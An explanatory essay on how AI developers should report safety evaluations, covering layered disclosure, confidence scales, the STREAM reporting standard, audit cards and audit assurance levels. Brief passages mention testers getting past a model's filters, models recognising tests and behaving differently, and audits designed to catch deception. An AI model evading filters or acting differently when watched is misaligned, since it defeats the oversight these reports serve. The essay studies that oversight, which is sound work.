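A developer worried about misleading readers might write that "Model Y may, under certain conditions, provide some assistance with certain cyber tasks, although these results are preliminary and subject to limitations." A court probably wouldn't call that misleading. But a bank deciding whether to give Model Y to its staff would learn nothing from it, and would probably rely on the model's reputation or the developer's marketing instead.

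Scalia mocked this kind of writing in *Omnicare*, asking whether companies would now have to write "In my highly tentative estimation". The majority answered that a company could explain the basis of its opinion or make clear how tentative it was. The Court had warned earlier, in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), that companies too afraid of leaving something out would bury shareholders in trivia.

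A useful test for each qualification is whether a reader would do anything differently without it. For Model Y, the outside firm's result passes easily, while a note that two of the 20 tasks contained typing errors probably doesn't. The developer could write:

> With its filters working, Model Y gives attackers little help, solving 2 of 20 exploit tasks. Outside testers got past the filters in an afternoon, and the model then solved 14. Until we fix this, only vetted customers will have access.

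This is nearly twice as long as the hedged version, but the bank can act on it.

When nobody knows the answer, the reader needs to be told so, and told what would settle the question. A bullet about the test database wasn't enough for Columbia's managers. The engineers could have said at the top of the slide that their model couldn't predict the damage from foam this large, and that they needed pictures of the wing.

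## How to build a layered report

The engineers who assessed Columbia's tiles put the crucial fact on their slide, but too low down. Safety reports have the same problem on a larger scale, because they contain hundreds of results and only a few fit next to the label. Layered disclosure is a way to choose those few. The developer arranges the report so that each short statement leads to a fuller one, from the label down to the methods. A reader who stops early will miss details but shouldn't be misled about the main point.

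### The four layers

The first layer is a line or two giving the label, the category that set it, its evidential status and the mitigation state.

The second layer is one or two sentences that give the qualified claim and the finding that counts most against it. Developers may find the second part hard to write because it undercuts their headline, so it helps to ask which result a well-informed critic would quote first. For the invented Model Y, that would be the 14 exploit tasks it solved after an outside firm got past its filters.

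The third layer is a table with a row for each finding. Each row gives the system tested, the comparison, the threshold and the main reason for doubt, and the developer marks the row that set the label. Without that mark, readers could guess the wrong row. Samadi describes an example, the weapons table in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In one row, people who had two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon scored 63% with help from Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it, a ratio of 2.53, which is below the threshold of 2.8. In another row, a model scored 0.912 on a virology task, above the threshold of 0.8.

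Anthropic requires these safeguards for any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, but a reader could easily think the virology score had decided which safeguards applied. The column heading also names Opus 4.6, although the 63% belongs to the older model, as a note above the table explains. The 63% has a margin of 13 points either way, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 3, a range that includes the threshold.

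The fourth layer contains the methods, the argument that leads from the findings to the label, and any dissent. Dissent is easy to lose because people who have to agree on one label tend to persuade themselves that it is right. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) warns climate scientists about this and suggests that each author write down a personal assessment before the group discussion. A developer's review panel could do the same and publish the range of assessments.

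A developer may have to keep some of the fourth layer secret. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) gives a redacted document partial credit if it explains what the developer withheld, why, and what readers can still assess. A developer that cuts a paragraph should put that explanation in its place.

### Rules between the layers

No statement should be stronger than the one beneath it. A statement is too strong if it could be false while the one beneath it is true. For example, GPT-4o's text could be more persuasive than professional writing in three of 12 instances without GPT-4o being more persuasive than professional writers in general, so a developer with only the first result can't put the second claim above it.

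Every statement should also link to the specific row or paragraph that supports it, not to a 300-page document. These links help the developer as well as the reader. An editor who had to link the two verdicts on Mythos 5's alignment risk would probably have noticed that Anthropic's executive summary didn't match the body of the card.

The third rule is that any caveat that would change a decision moves up to the layer where the reader makes that decision. Without this rule, a summary could satisfy the other two and still mislead a customer. "Model Y solved 2 of 20 exploit tasks with its filters on" follows from the lower layers and could link to the right row, but it leaves out what happened when the filters failed.

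This rule tends to crowd the top of the report. If one label needs four or five caveats beside it, the label probably covers too much, and the developer should split it.

### GPT-4o's "Medium" in four layers

Here is how OpenAI could have reported GPT-4o's rating in August 2024, using only what it published. The references in curly brackets are the links.

Layer 1, the label:

> GPT-4o, overall risk: Medium, for written persuasion only. Shown, by a narrow margin. The same before and after safeguards. {Row 1}

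Layer 2, the claim and the finding that counts most against it:

> GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's political opinions enough to cross OpenAI's threshold for Medium, which is roughly the persuasiveness of ordinary human writing. {Row 1, Note B} Overall, they were no more persuasive than articles by professional writers. {Row 1, Note A}

Layer 3, the findings:

| Row | Area | Finding | Comparison | Level | Main doubt |
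|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written persuasion | Not more persuasive overall; more persuasive in 3 of 12 instances | Articles by professional writers | Medium, marginally. **Sets the label** | No follow-up to see whether the effects lasted |
| 2 | Spoken persuasion | 78% of the human effect for audio clips, 65% for conversations | Human speakers | Low | Measured a hypothetical party preference |
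| 3 | Cybersecurity | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Three levels of difficulty | Low | Better tools might raise the scores |
| 4 | Biological threats | Gave too little help to reach Medium; scored 69% on separate questions about practical knowledge | People using the internet, in the main study | Low | Tested answers to questions, not laboratory work |
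| 5 | Autonomy | Failed all 100 trials of self-replication; no significant gain in METR's separate tests | GPT-4, in METR's tests | Low | METR used a simple agent |

Layer 4, methods, argument and dissent:

> Note A describes the methods. In the written study, people gave their opinions on abortion, the minimum wage and immigration after reading an article by GPT-4o, using a GPT-4o chatbot, or reading an article by a professional writer. The number of participants and the margins of error were not published. In the spoken study, more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races listened to or talked with GPT-4o or a human, then stated a party preference. Most of the effect had gone a week later for both human speakers and GPT-4o. Note B gives the argument for the rating. OpenAI set its persuasion thresholds before the tests, but their values were not published. Written persuasion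 crossed the threshold for Medium and spoken persuasion did not. The highest category determines the overall level, so the overall level is Medium. Matching ordinary human writing is enough for Medium because a model can produce it very cheaply. Note C records doubts and dissent. Some outside testers worried that false information would be more persuasive when spoken. Speech scored Low and text Medium, but the two studies used different measures, so they don't settle the question. Any disagreements within the Safety Advisory Group were not published. If a repeat of the written study fell below the threshold, the overall rating would return to Low.

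The second sentence of layer 2 gives the comparison with professional writers, though this choice is debatable. The comparison doesn't contradict the rating, but it corrects the belief that GPT-4o persuades people better than professionals do, which is probably the most damaging mistake a reader could make. The low result for voice also counts against a broad reading of "Medium", but the word "written" in the label already excludes voice. The fading of the effects concerns only speech, which didn't set the label.

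The layout also makes gaps easy to see. "Not published" appears four times in the notes, and OpenAI could have replaced each one with a few words of information or a reason for withholding it. Few readers would notice that the number of participants was missing from ordinary paragraphs.

Samadi recommends putting a label's qualifications as close as possible to where readers see the label. For GPT-4o, he lists the modality, the threshold, the comparison, the time interval, and the difference between the overall result and individual instances. The first two layers here cover most of that list but omit the time interval, because there was nothing to report for text.

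### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC has published layered reports for decades. Each of its working groups produces a full report, a technical summary and a summary for policymakers, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. AI developers have no equivalent, but they could ask the people who ran each test to approve every sentence about it in the first two layers.

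Lee, Calvin and colleagues' *Synthesis Report of the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)* ends each paragraph of its summary with the numbers of the supporting sections, figures and tables in curly brackets. A paragraph may make half a dozen claims but have only one set of brackets, so readers must work out which section supports which claim. Links after each sentence, as in the GPT-4o example, avoid this problem.

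IPCC authors also distinguish how likely something is from how good the evidence is. Phrases such as "very likely", which Budescu and colleagues tested, express probability. Confidence has a separate five-level scale, from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues base it on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the degree of agreement (low, medium or high). They warn authors not to read confidence as a probability, so low confidence in a claim doesn't mean the claim is probably false.

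Rating evidence and agreement separately would be useful in AI reports. For example, Anthropic's survey of 16 employees on automated research found high agreement but provided limited evidence. Reporting only that "all 16 agreed" would make the result sound much firmer than reporting "high agreement, limited evidence".

Confidence can also vary within a sentence. In one sentence, Lee and colleagues report with medium confidence that climate change has slowed the growth of agricultural productivity worldwide over the past 50 years, and with high confidence that the harm fell mainly in middle and low latitudes. A single rating would have misstated their confidence in one of these claims.

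Most IPCC findings carry only one of the two ratings. Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and then they don't need to state the confidence. AI developers should probably print both, as in "Risk: very low. Confidence: medium." A company that has to decide whether to release a model can't wait until it is highly confident, and an estimate based on poor evidence may still be the best available. When Anthropic changed its misalignment verdict from "very low" to "low" because of increased uncertainty, a second rating would have shown readers that its confidence had fallen.

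Mastrandrea and colleagues also match the precision of a statement to what scientists know. If scientists understand a process poorly, they describe only the evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they state their confidence in the direction where they can. They give a probability only when they have the information for one, and with enough information they should give the numbers without the verbal phrase. Similarly, an AI developer that knows a filter reduces misuse, but not by how much, should write "reduces misuse by an unknown amount", not "greatly reduces misuse".

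The reasoning behind each rating goes in a "traceable account", the guidance's term for a passage in the underlying chapter that describes the evidence and how the authors weighed it. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2017) records that an outside review of the IPCC had recommended such accounts. Note B in the GPT-4o example corresponds to a traceable account.

Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* mentions criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. If climate scientists have trouble with written guidance, AI developers will too. Most readers can probably follow no more than two short scales, with their definitions printed in the report.

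### GRADE's reasons for doubt

Health organisations in many countries use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so the evidence on a treatment might be high certainty for pain and low certainty for survival. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons, and they have to name the ones they used, so readers can see why the evidence is weak.

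All five have rough counterparts in AI testing.

| Reason in GRADE | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The model may have recognised the test and behaved differently |
| Inconsistency | Two tests of the same ability point to different levels |
| Indirectness | Testers used safe stand-in tasks in place of dangerous ones |
| Imprecision | So few tasks or runs that chance could carry the result over the threshold |
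| Publication bias | The developer ran other tests and left them out |

Reviewers present the ratings in a summary-of-findings table, with a row for each outcome that gives the size of the effect, the amount of evidence and the certainty. Notes explain each reduction in certainty, so a critic can dispute one reduction without disputing the whole verdict. The "main doubt" column in the GPT-4o table follows the same idea, and most of its entries are forms of indirectness.

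Copying GRADE's four levels would be harder. Reviewers start from "high" because a well-run randomised trial measures the effect of a treatment directly. A benchmark that stands in for a cyberattack has no such starting point, so a developer's choice of starting level would largely determine the final rating. GRADE's named reasons are useful even without an overall score.

### Tests of layered guidelines

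GRADE also led to experiments with layered reports. DECIDE, a research project on communicating medical evidence, used tests with clinicians to develop a multilayered format for electronic guidelines. *Developing and evaluating communication strategies to support informed decisions and practice* describes the top layer as the minimum a health professional needs to understand and act on a recommendation. This is a good standard for AI reports too, because it starts from what the reader has to do. DECIDE first used the format in a Norwegian guideline on preventing blood clots. In 2015, Kristiansen and colleagues published an account of how the format was developed.

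Tests during development are good at finding faults. The panel behind Canadian exercise guidelines for people with spinal cord injuries recommended presenting them online in layers, so that readers who wanted more detail could go deeper. *Translating the international scientific spinal cord injury exercise guidelines* describes a pilot test of a first version. Six panel members gave it median scores between 4.5 and 6 out of 7. Some thought the main diagram was unclear, especially for adults who didn't yet exercise. Interviews with three adults with spinal cord injuries confirmed that the presentation and terms needed explaining. With only nine people, the test couldn't show whether layers help.

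Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues tested that more directly in a randomised trial in Kenya, reported in *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development* (2013). The participants were health professionals about to write national guidelines on newborn care. The topics were feeding sick babies, hand hygiene, and skin-to-skin contact between small babies and a parent. Each participant received one topic as a full research review, another as a review with a summary-of-findings table, and the third as a layered pack. The pack contained a short summary, then a report written for Kenyan conditions, then the full review.

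Participants received the materials a month before the workshop, where they had up to 45 minutes to answer questions with the packs in front of them. The 65 who completed the main questions answered correctly 70% of the time with the full review alone, 61% with the added table and 62% with the layered pack. None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 40 percentage points or more, so layers might have helped a little or done moderate harm.

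Participants did, though, rate the layered pack about half a point higher than the full review for clarity and accessibility. Of those who compared the full reviews with the short reports, 60% found the reviews harder to read. This is somewhat worrying, because if layers make a report feel clearer without making readers more accurate, a developer could mistake readers' satisfaction for understanding.

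### Readers who stop at the top

The main objection to layered reports is that many people won't read past the first layer. The best evidence for it comes from privacy policies. In late 2008, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues randomly gave 749 internet users one of 15 versions of a company's policy and asked them questions about it (*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*). Some saw an ordinary policy, some saw a layered one with a one-screen summary that linked to the full text, and some saw a standardised report called Privacy Finder.

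Only three of the six companies had layered versions, so the fairest comparison uses those three. The table combines the published results for them, weighted by number of participants.

| Question | Correct with the ordinary policy | Correct with the layered policy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 95% | 79% |
| Does the company link to a form for leaving its email list? | 56% | 47% |
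| May it share your email address with a company that might send you marketing? | 55% | 57% |
| May it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 35% | 28% |

There were three possible answers, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The gap on cookies is far too large to be due to chance, but the other gaps could be. So layering clearly hurt readers on the easiest question, which most people could answer from the full policy by searching for one word. Many readers got the harder questions wrong in either format, and most got the one on telemarketing wrong.

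McDonald and colleagues inferred from the wrong answers that few people had gone on to read the full policy. That is plausible, because accuracy fell most where the short layer left information out or only implied it. They had also found in earlier tests that people rarely opened the collapsible parts of Privacy Finder, so they showed it fully expanded in this study.

Readers didn't seem to notice what they had missed. They rated layered policies 4.8 out of 7 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.4 for the others, and were about equally confident in their understanding of every format. The Kenyan participants had also preferred a layered pack that didn't improve their answers.

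Readers of AI safety reports may be more careful than McDonald and colleagues' participants, who were recruited through Craigslist and personal contacts and offered a chance to win a $75 gift certificate. A bank choosing a model, for example, has real money at stake. But the participants had a specific question to answer, which gave them a reason to keep looking. Someone who reads "Medium" in a news story has no such question and may not suspect that anything is missing.

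### What the first two layers must carry

The first two layers therefore have to be enough on their own. McDonald and colleagues conclude, more harshly, that a layered privacy notice effectively hides information unless its one-page summary can cover every topic readers care about. AI developers can't fit every topic on a page either, but they can make sure that nothing in the lower layers would reverse a reader's view of the label.

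The top layer should state facts explicitly, because readers can miss what is only implied. The short layer of one policy mentioned that users could turn off cookies in their browser but didn't state that the site used them. Only 69% of its readers answered the cookie question correctly, compared with 86% for the same company's ordinary policy. The GPT-4o label has the same problem. Readers can work out from "for written persuasion only" that everything else was Low, but only if they know OpenAI's combination rule. Adding the six words "Low in all other areas tested" would fix this.

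The wording of links matters too. One company's short layer labeled the link for leaving its mailing list "Web form", and 18% of readers found the right answer. Another company explained the choice in its short layer, and 92% found it. A link in a safety report should therefore describe what it leads to. For example, replacing "See full system card" with "Outside testers got past the filters: 14 of 20 tasks solved" informs customers even if they never click.

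Standard fields may work better than letting each developer decide what to summarise. Privacy Finder requires a company to declare whether it uses phone numbers for telemarketing. For the same three companies, about 67% of Privacy Finder readers answered a question about this correctly, roughly twice the share among readers of the ordinary policies. Crompton (2010) reports in *Better Formats for Privacy Notices* that later research from the same group favoured a standard table modelled on food labels over other formats, including layered notices.

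A developer can combine the two approaches by giving the first two layers fixed fields: the category that set the label, evidential status, mitigation state, main comparison, the finding that counts most against the label, and what the developer will do as a result. An empty field should read "not tested" or "not published", because readers are unlikely to notice that information is missing if they never expected it. The GPT-4o example lacks the last field, which could have read "No new restrictions", since the system card describes no safeguard that followed from the persuasion score.

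### A check with readers

Developers can test whether readers understand the top layers of a report. Before publication, the developer shows the first two layers to people who didn't work on the report and asks them what the tests found. It then publishes the share who answered each question correctly. This check is a proposal, not an established standard for AI reports.

For GPT-4o, the questions could be:

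- Did written or spoken material set the rating?
- Overall, was GPT-4o's writing more persuasive than professional writers' articles?
- What level did GPT-4o receive for cybersecurity?
- Did the effects of the written material last a week?

Each question needs "The summary doesn't say" as an option. This is the right answer to the last question, and it tests whether readers can recognise what the summary leaves out. The developer should also ask readers how sure they are, since a confident wrong answer does more harm than an admitted guess. The developer could show a second group only the word "Medium" to measure how much the extra sentences help.

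Testing documents in this way has worked elsewhere. British hospital nurses use a guide to preparing and giving injectable medicines. *User Testing to Improve Retrieval and Comprehension of Information in Guidelines* reports that many practising nurses couldn't find or understand important points in it. The researchers revised it over several rounds of testing. *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration* describes a randomised simulation in which nurses with a user-tested version made fewer errors and took less time. These studies tested instructions, not risk verdicts, but they measured what people did with a document and not just whether they liked it.

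The check doesn't need many readers. With 100 readers, a result of 80% correct has a margin of error of about 8 points, and with 50 it is about 11. Smaller sessions are enough to find out why people answer incorrectly. Fearns, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the user experience of patient versions of clinical guidelines*, had 13 people with glaucoma and one carer think aloud as they used a guideline, then fixed the problems that came up. Each round needs new readers, since anyone who has seen the questions will know what to look for.

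A developer could pass a reader comprehension test by asking easy questions or testing only its own engineers. An outside group should write the questions, and the test readers should resemble the people who will use the label, such as customers, journalists and officials. The developer should publish the questions and report the results for each one separately, because an average could hide a question that most readers got wrong.

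A high score would show that readers understood the report, not that its verdict was right. Readers could fully understand an argument as weak as the one METR found in Anthropic's section on automated research. In his audit framework, Samadi similarly scores the quality of a document separately from confidence in its evidence.

An invented result for GPT-4o might look like this:

> We showed the first two layers to 100 people outside the company. Of these, 91 knew that written material had determined the rating, and 78 knew that GPT-4o was no more persuasive than professional writers overall. Only 34 realised that the summary did not cover whether the effects lasted.

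In that case, OpenAI would need to add a sentence such as "We did not measure whether these effects lasted" to the second layer and test it again on new readers.

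## What AI reports now disclose beneath their labels

A link from a label to its findings helps only if the developer has published the findings. Researchers have checked in some detail whether developers do this for chemical and biological weapons, where labels such as "High" and "CB-1" determine which safeguards a model gets. They used a reporting standard from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025).

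### The STREAM standard

STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting results on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Many match the parts of a qualified claim, such as which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how well human experts did on the same test. Others cover the test itself, such as who wrote the answer key. All of this has to be in the developer's own report. If a benchmark's creators published experts' scores and the developer doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit for them, because readers would have to know where else to look.

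The most important criteria for a label cover the step from results to conclusion. For partial credit, the developer must state what it concluded about the model's capability and risk, and what it did as a result. For full credit, it must also explain how much each evaluation contributed and describe any other important evidence. If it followed a fixed rule, such as raising the risk level when a model crosses the threshold on three of five tests, it only has to state the rule.

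Under another criterion, the developer must state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it recorded this in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer tells the British and American government AI institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five things happen. These include the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. A reader who has the rule and the results can check the label.

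A second invented example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, but a score above 60% is only weak evidence of that skill, because picking the right answer is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A table that gave only the score and the 60% threshold would make the two outcomes look equally informative.

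STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A developer could get full marks for a badly designed test by describing it fully, and outsiders could then see its flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe, but a headline such as "Model X scores 90% on biosafety transparency" would make readers likely to do so.

### Three reports compared with the standard

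In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, so the comparison measures what the companies chose to disclose, not whether they complied. The three researchers had helped write STREAM. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

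Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. For example, a developer describes either its human graders or its automatic grader, so the comparison counts only 23. For 16 of these, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those 16, at least one report met it fully. No report met the other seven even partly. These totals take the best result for each criterion from all three reports, so they make the companies' disclosure look more complete than it is. Individual evaluations met far fewer criteria.

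| Report | Evaluation | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | The best-reported evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-reported evaluations | 5 of 19 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory problems, but each left out something that a competitor reported. Google DeepMind was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for its results, but it omitted human experts' scores, which the other two gave.

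Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could learn only that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the test. Even so, a reader who saw the experts' scores would conclude that the model was about as good as experts or better.

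OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to choose one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation. But OpenAI didn't warn that an easier format might hide progress, so readers would reasonably have concluded that o3 was no improvement over o1.

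Anthropic described one of its tests as 33 private questions about biological weapons and the steps for making them. Readers couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which greatly affects how worrying a high score is. One sample question, with the name of the pathogen blacked out, would probably have shown which.

Seven things were missing from every report, including sample questions and a full account of how testers tried to get the best performance out of the model. No company stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion, which was the most serious gap for anyone checking a label. Stein-Perlman had made the same complaint about OpenAI's biology verdict on o3.

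Developers have since published some of this information, such as OpenAI's indicative thresholds for Astra's biology tests and Anthropic's 85% threshold on CoBench. But OpenAI makes its final decision holistically, so readers know the threshold for each test but not which combination of results would have kept Astra below High. Reed and colleagues accept that developers can have good reasons to judge holistically, but suggest that they publish an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk, while remaining free to change their minds.

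Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues picked companies that were already among the most open. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little to compare. McCaslin and colleagues also set a very high bar, since they consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. One criterion is a forecast of how the model's performance might improve in the following months, which is useful for planning but isn't needed to check the current label.

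### Three kinds of card

Researchers have also proposed three formats with confusingly similar names. They differ mainly in what one card describes and who fills it in.

| Format | What one card describes | Who fills it in | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards (2025) | One audit of an AI system | The people reporting the audit | Who the auditors were, what they had access to and who paid them |
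| EvalCards (2025) | One model | The developer | A short overview of every test, with its metric and prompting method |
| Evaluation Cards (2026) | A model or a benchmark, with its published results | Mostly software, from public sources | Comparisons between sources, and a list of missing settings |

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed a reporting format around the circumstances of a test. Two outside teams that run the same benchmark can deserve different amounts of trust, for instance if one had three months with the model's safeguards off and the other had a week with them on. The researchers scored 20 reports on AI models from 2023 to early 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. Reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 for access and resources.

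The lowest average, 0.15, was for integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid. Three of the 20 reports gave minimal information and the other 17 gave none. Reports also varied within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44 across all topics. These scores measure only thoroughness, so a report that disclosed that nobody had reviewed its methods, and explained why, would get full marks for that topic.

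In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) wanted a summary that developers could write easily and readers could find next to the model. They tried to fill in cards for three models from public documents. For OLMo 2, the developers reported safety as one average over six datasets, 80.6. A model could get that average by scoring about 97 on five datasets and zero on the sixth, and readers could not tell from the card whether the problem was toxicity, bias or something else. For Gemini Flash 2.0, Google mentioned an internal safety review but gave no findings from it in the release blog.

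Dhar and colleagues wrote "N.A" in a field when they found nothing for it. This is better than omitting the field, because readers can see the gap. But "N.A" doesn't distinguish a test that nobody ran from one whose results the developer kept private, and those two cases should worry a reader for different reasons.

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) automated most of the work in *Evaluation Cards*. Their software collects published results, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and shows where each score came from. For example, it traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to a result for one subset, MATH-500, published by the comparison site Artificial Analysis. Each card has a default view with plain statements such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", and a research view that lists the missing settings.

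The three formats help a reader find and compare scores or judge the testers. None of them replaces STREAM for checking a safety label, because only STREAM has a criterion devoted to how the results led to the developer's verdict.

### How much the public record leaves out

Ghosh and colleagues applied their cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the public record lacked at least one of the few settings needed to rerun the test. The limit on answer length was missing 95.6% of the time. This limit can matter a great deal for a dangerous-capability test, because a model that is cut off fails tasks it might otherwise have completed.

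Ghosh and colleagues also looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%. Part of this gap may come from how the records were collected. The software imports records from several standard testing tools, which log these settings automatically, but a developer that publishes its scores in a blog post leaves no log to import.

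Readers can seldom check one source against another, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings. Where there are several sources, how often they disagree depends on what one counts. Scores differed by more than the 5% threshold set by Ghosh and colleagues in 7.2% of all pairings with more than one source, but in 51.9% of the 181 groups in which different organisations reported the same metric. Either figure would be accurate on its own, but the two would give readers opposite impressions.

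The cards also give each benchmark a completeness score, the share of 28 fields that can be filled from the public record. The median is 10.7%, or three fields. Every benchmark has two fields filled, the score and the type of score, so the typical benchmark has roughly one more. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately assign no letter grades, pass marks or rankings, but this percentage is still a summary label. Readers need to know both what a benchmark measures and its known limitations, yet the percentage would be the same whichever of these the third field described.

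The percentage also depends on what the software could find. Ghosh and colleagues had matching descriptive records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably has no such record, even if its creators described it thoroughly in a paper. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the gaps belong to the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is fair, but readers could take "10.7% documented" as a judgment of the people who made the benchmarks, some of whom may have published in a place the software didn't read.

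### Scores without a margin of error

Margins of error and other measures of variability are often missing too. Of the 28 evaluations of AI hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 21 gave no such measure and only four gave one for every result. These were scholarly studies of fairness, so the proportion may not carry over to developers' safety reports. But academic authors usually have more time and less commercial pressure than a company about to release a model.

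A margin of error can also leave out the largest uncertainty, such as the choice of cut-off. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified job applicants whose names suggested that they were white or Black men. A ranking counted as unfair if one group's chance of being in the top 50 was too low relative to the other's. With the usual cut-off of 80%, 55.4% of the rankings were unfair, with a margin of about 1.3 percentage points. With a cut-off of two-thirds, which is roughly where a gap becomes statistically significant with 50 places, 20.7% were unfair, with a margin of about one point.

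Both margins are small because the experiment was large, and neither includes the 35-point difference that came from the choice of cut-off. Wilson and colleagues propose reporting the whole range, from about 20% to 57%. An AI developer that could defend two different thresholds could likewise report the verdict under each.

### Evidence that has to stay secret

Some details would help attackers, such as a question that names a pathogen and describes how to modify it. Others are trade secrets, which may include the methods a company uses to get the best performance from its models. STREAM allows a developer to withhold such details without losing credit, but only if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report.

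Developers can often redact less than they think. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample question with the pathogen and the genetic changes blacked out. Readers can still see that the answer needs a step-by-step laboratory procedure, that the redacted steps run to about 600 words, and that the question is of average difficulty for the test. These details are enough for readers to judge what kind of ability a high score would represent.

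When a whole result has to go, a redaction statement should do more than describe what the developer removed and why, which SB 53 already requires of large developers. A reader also needs to know who has seen the material, what they concluded, and whether the label depends on it. For an invented model, the statement could read:

> We left out the results of four tests because they name specific pathogens. An outside laboratory read all four in full and agreed that the model is below the threshold on each. The published tests alone would not support our "low" rating.

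A developer would most like to drop the last sentence. Without it, a reader might assume that the hidden tests only confirm what the published ones show. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples of good reporting, the developer cites unpublished testing of 12 threat scenarios as "important evidence" that a higher risk level wasn't warranted. The developer adds that six government specialists agreed with its rating, and a reader has to rely almost entirely on those specialists.

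Outside reviewers should also specify what they agree with. They might confirm that the company ran the tests as described, that the tests were good, or that the verdict is right. METR separated such questions in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Levels of audit

How much readers can rely on an outside check depends on how deep it went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The last column of the table lists what readers would still have to take on trust at each level.

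| Level | What the auditors do | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks or months, read some internal documents and interview key staff | The company's written statements, for example about training, and that its other systems are no riskier |
| AAL-2 | Spend months or more on the company's systems and practices, remove all safeguards, and repeat some of the company's own tests | That nobody set out to deceive the auditors |
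| AAL-3 | Work with the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to investigate any concern | That no well-hidden deception escaped them |
| AAL-4 | Check continuously, using methods designed to catch active deception | The auditors' own competence and honesty |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had reached and thought AAL-2 would become practical in the first half of the year. The upper two levels weren't yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of them work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits. However, they are modest about what the lower levels can detect, which doesn't help sell those audits.

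An accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the company. Auditors might correctly find that a flagship product has good safeguards but never look at a more capable model that the company uses internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The product can also change after the audit, for instance if the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

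Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public usually gets only a summary or a redacted version. Because the audit would also be partly hidden, outsiders would have to judge the auditors instead of the evidence, and they would need to know who chose and paid the auditors. Staufer and colleagues found that reports almost never disclosed this.

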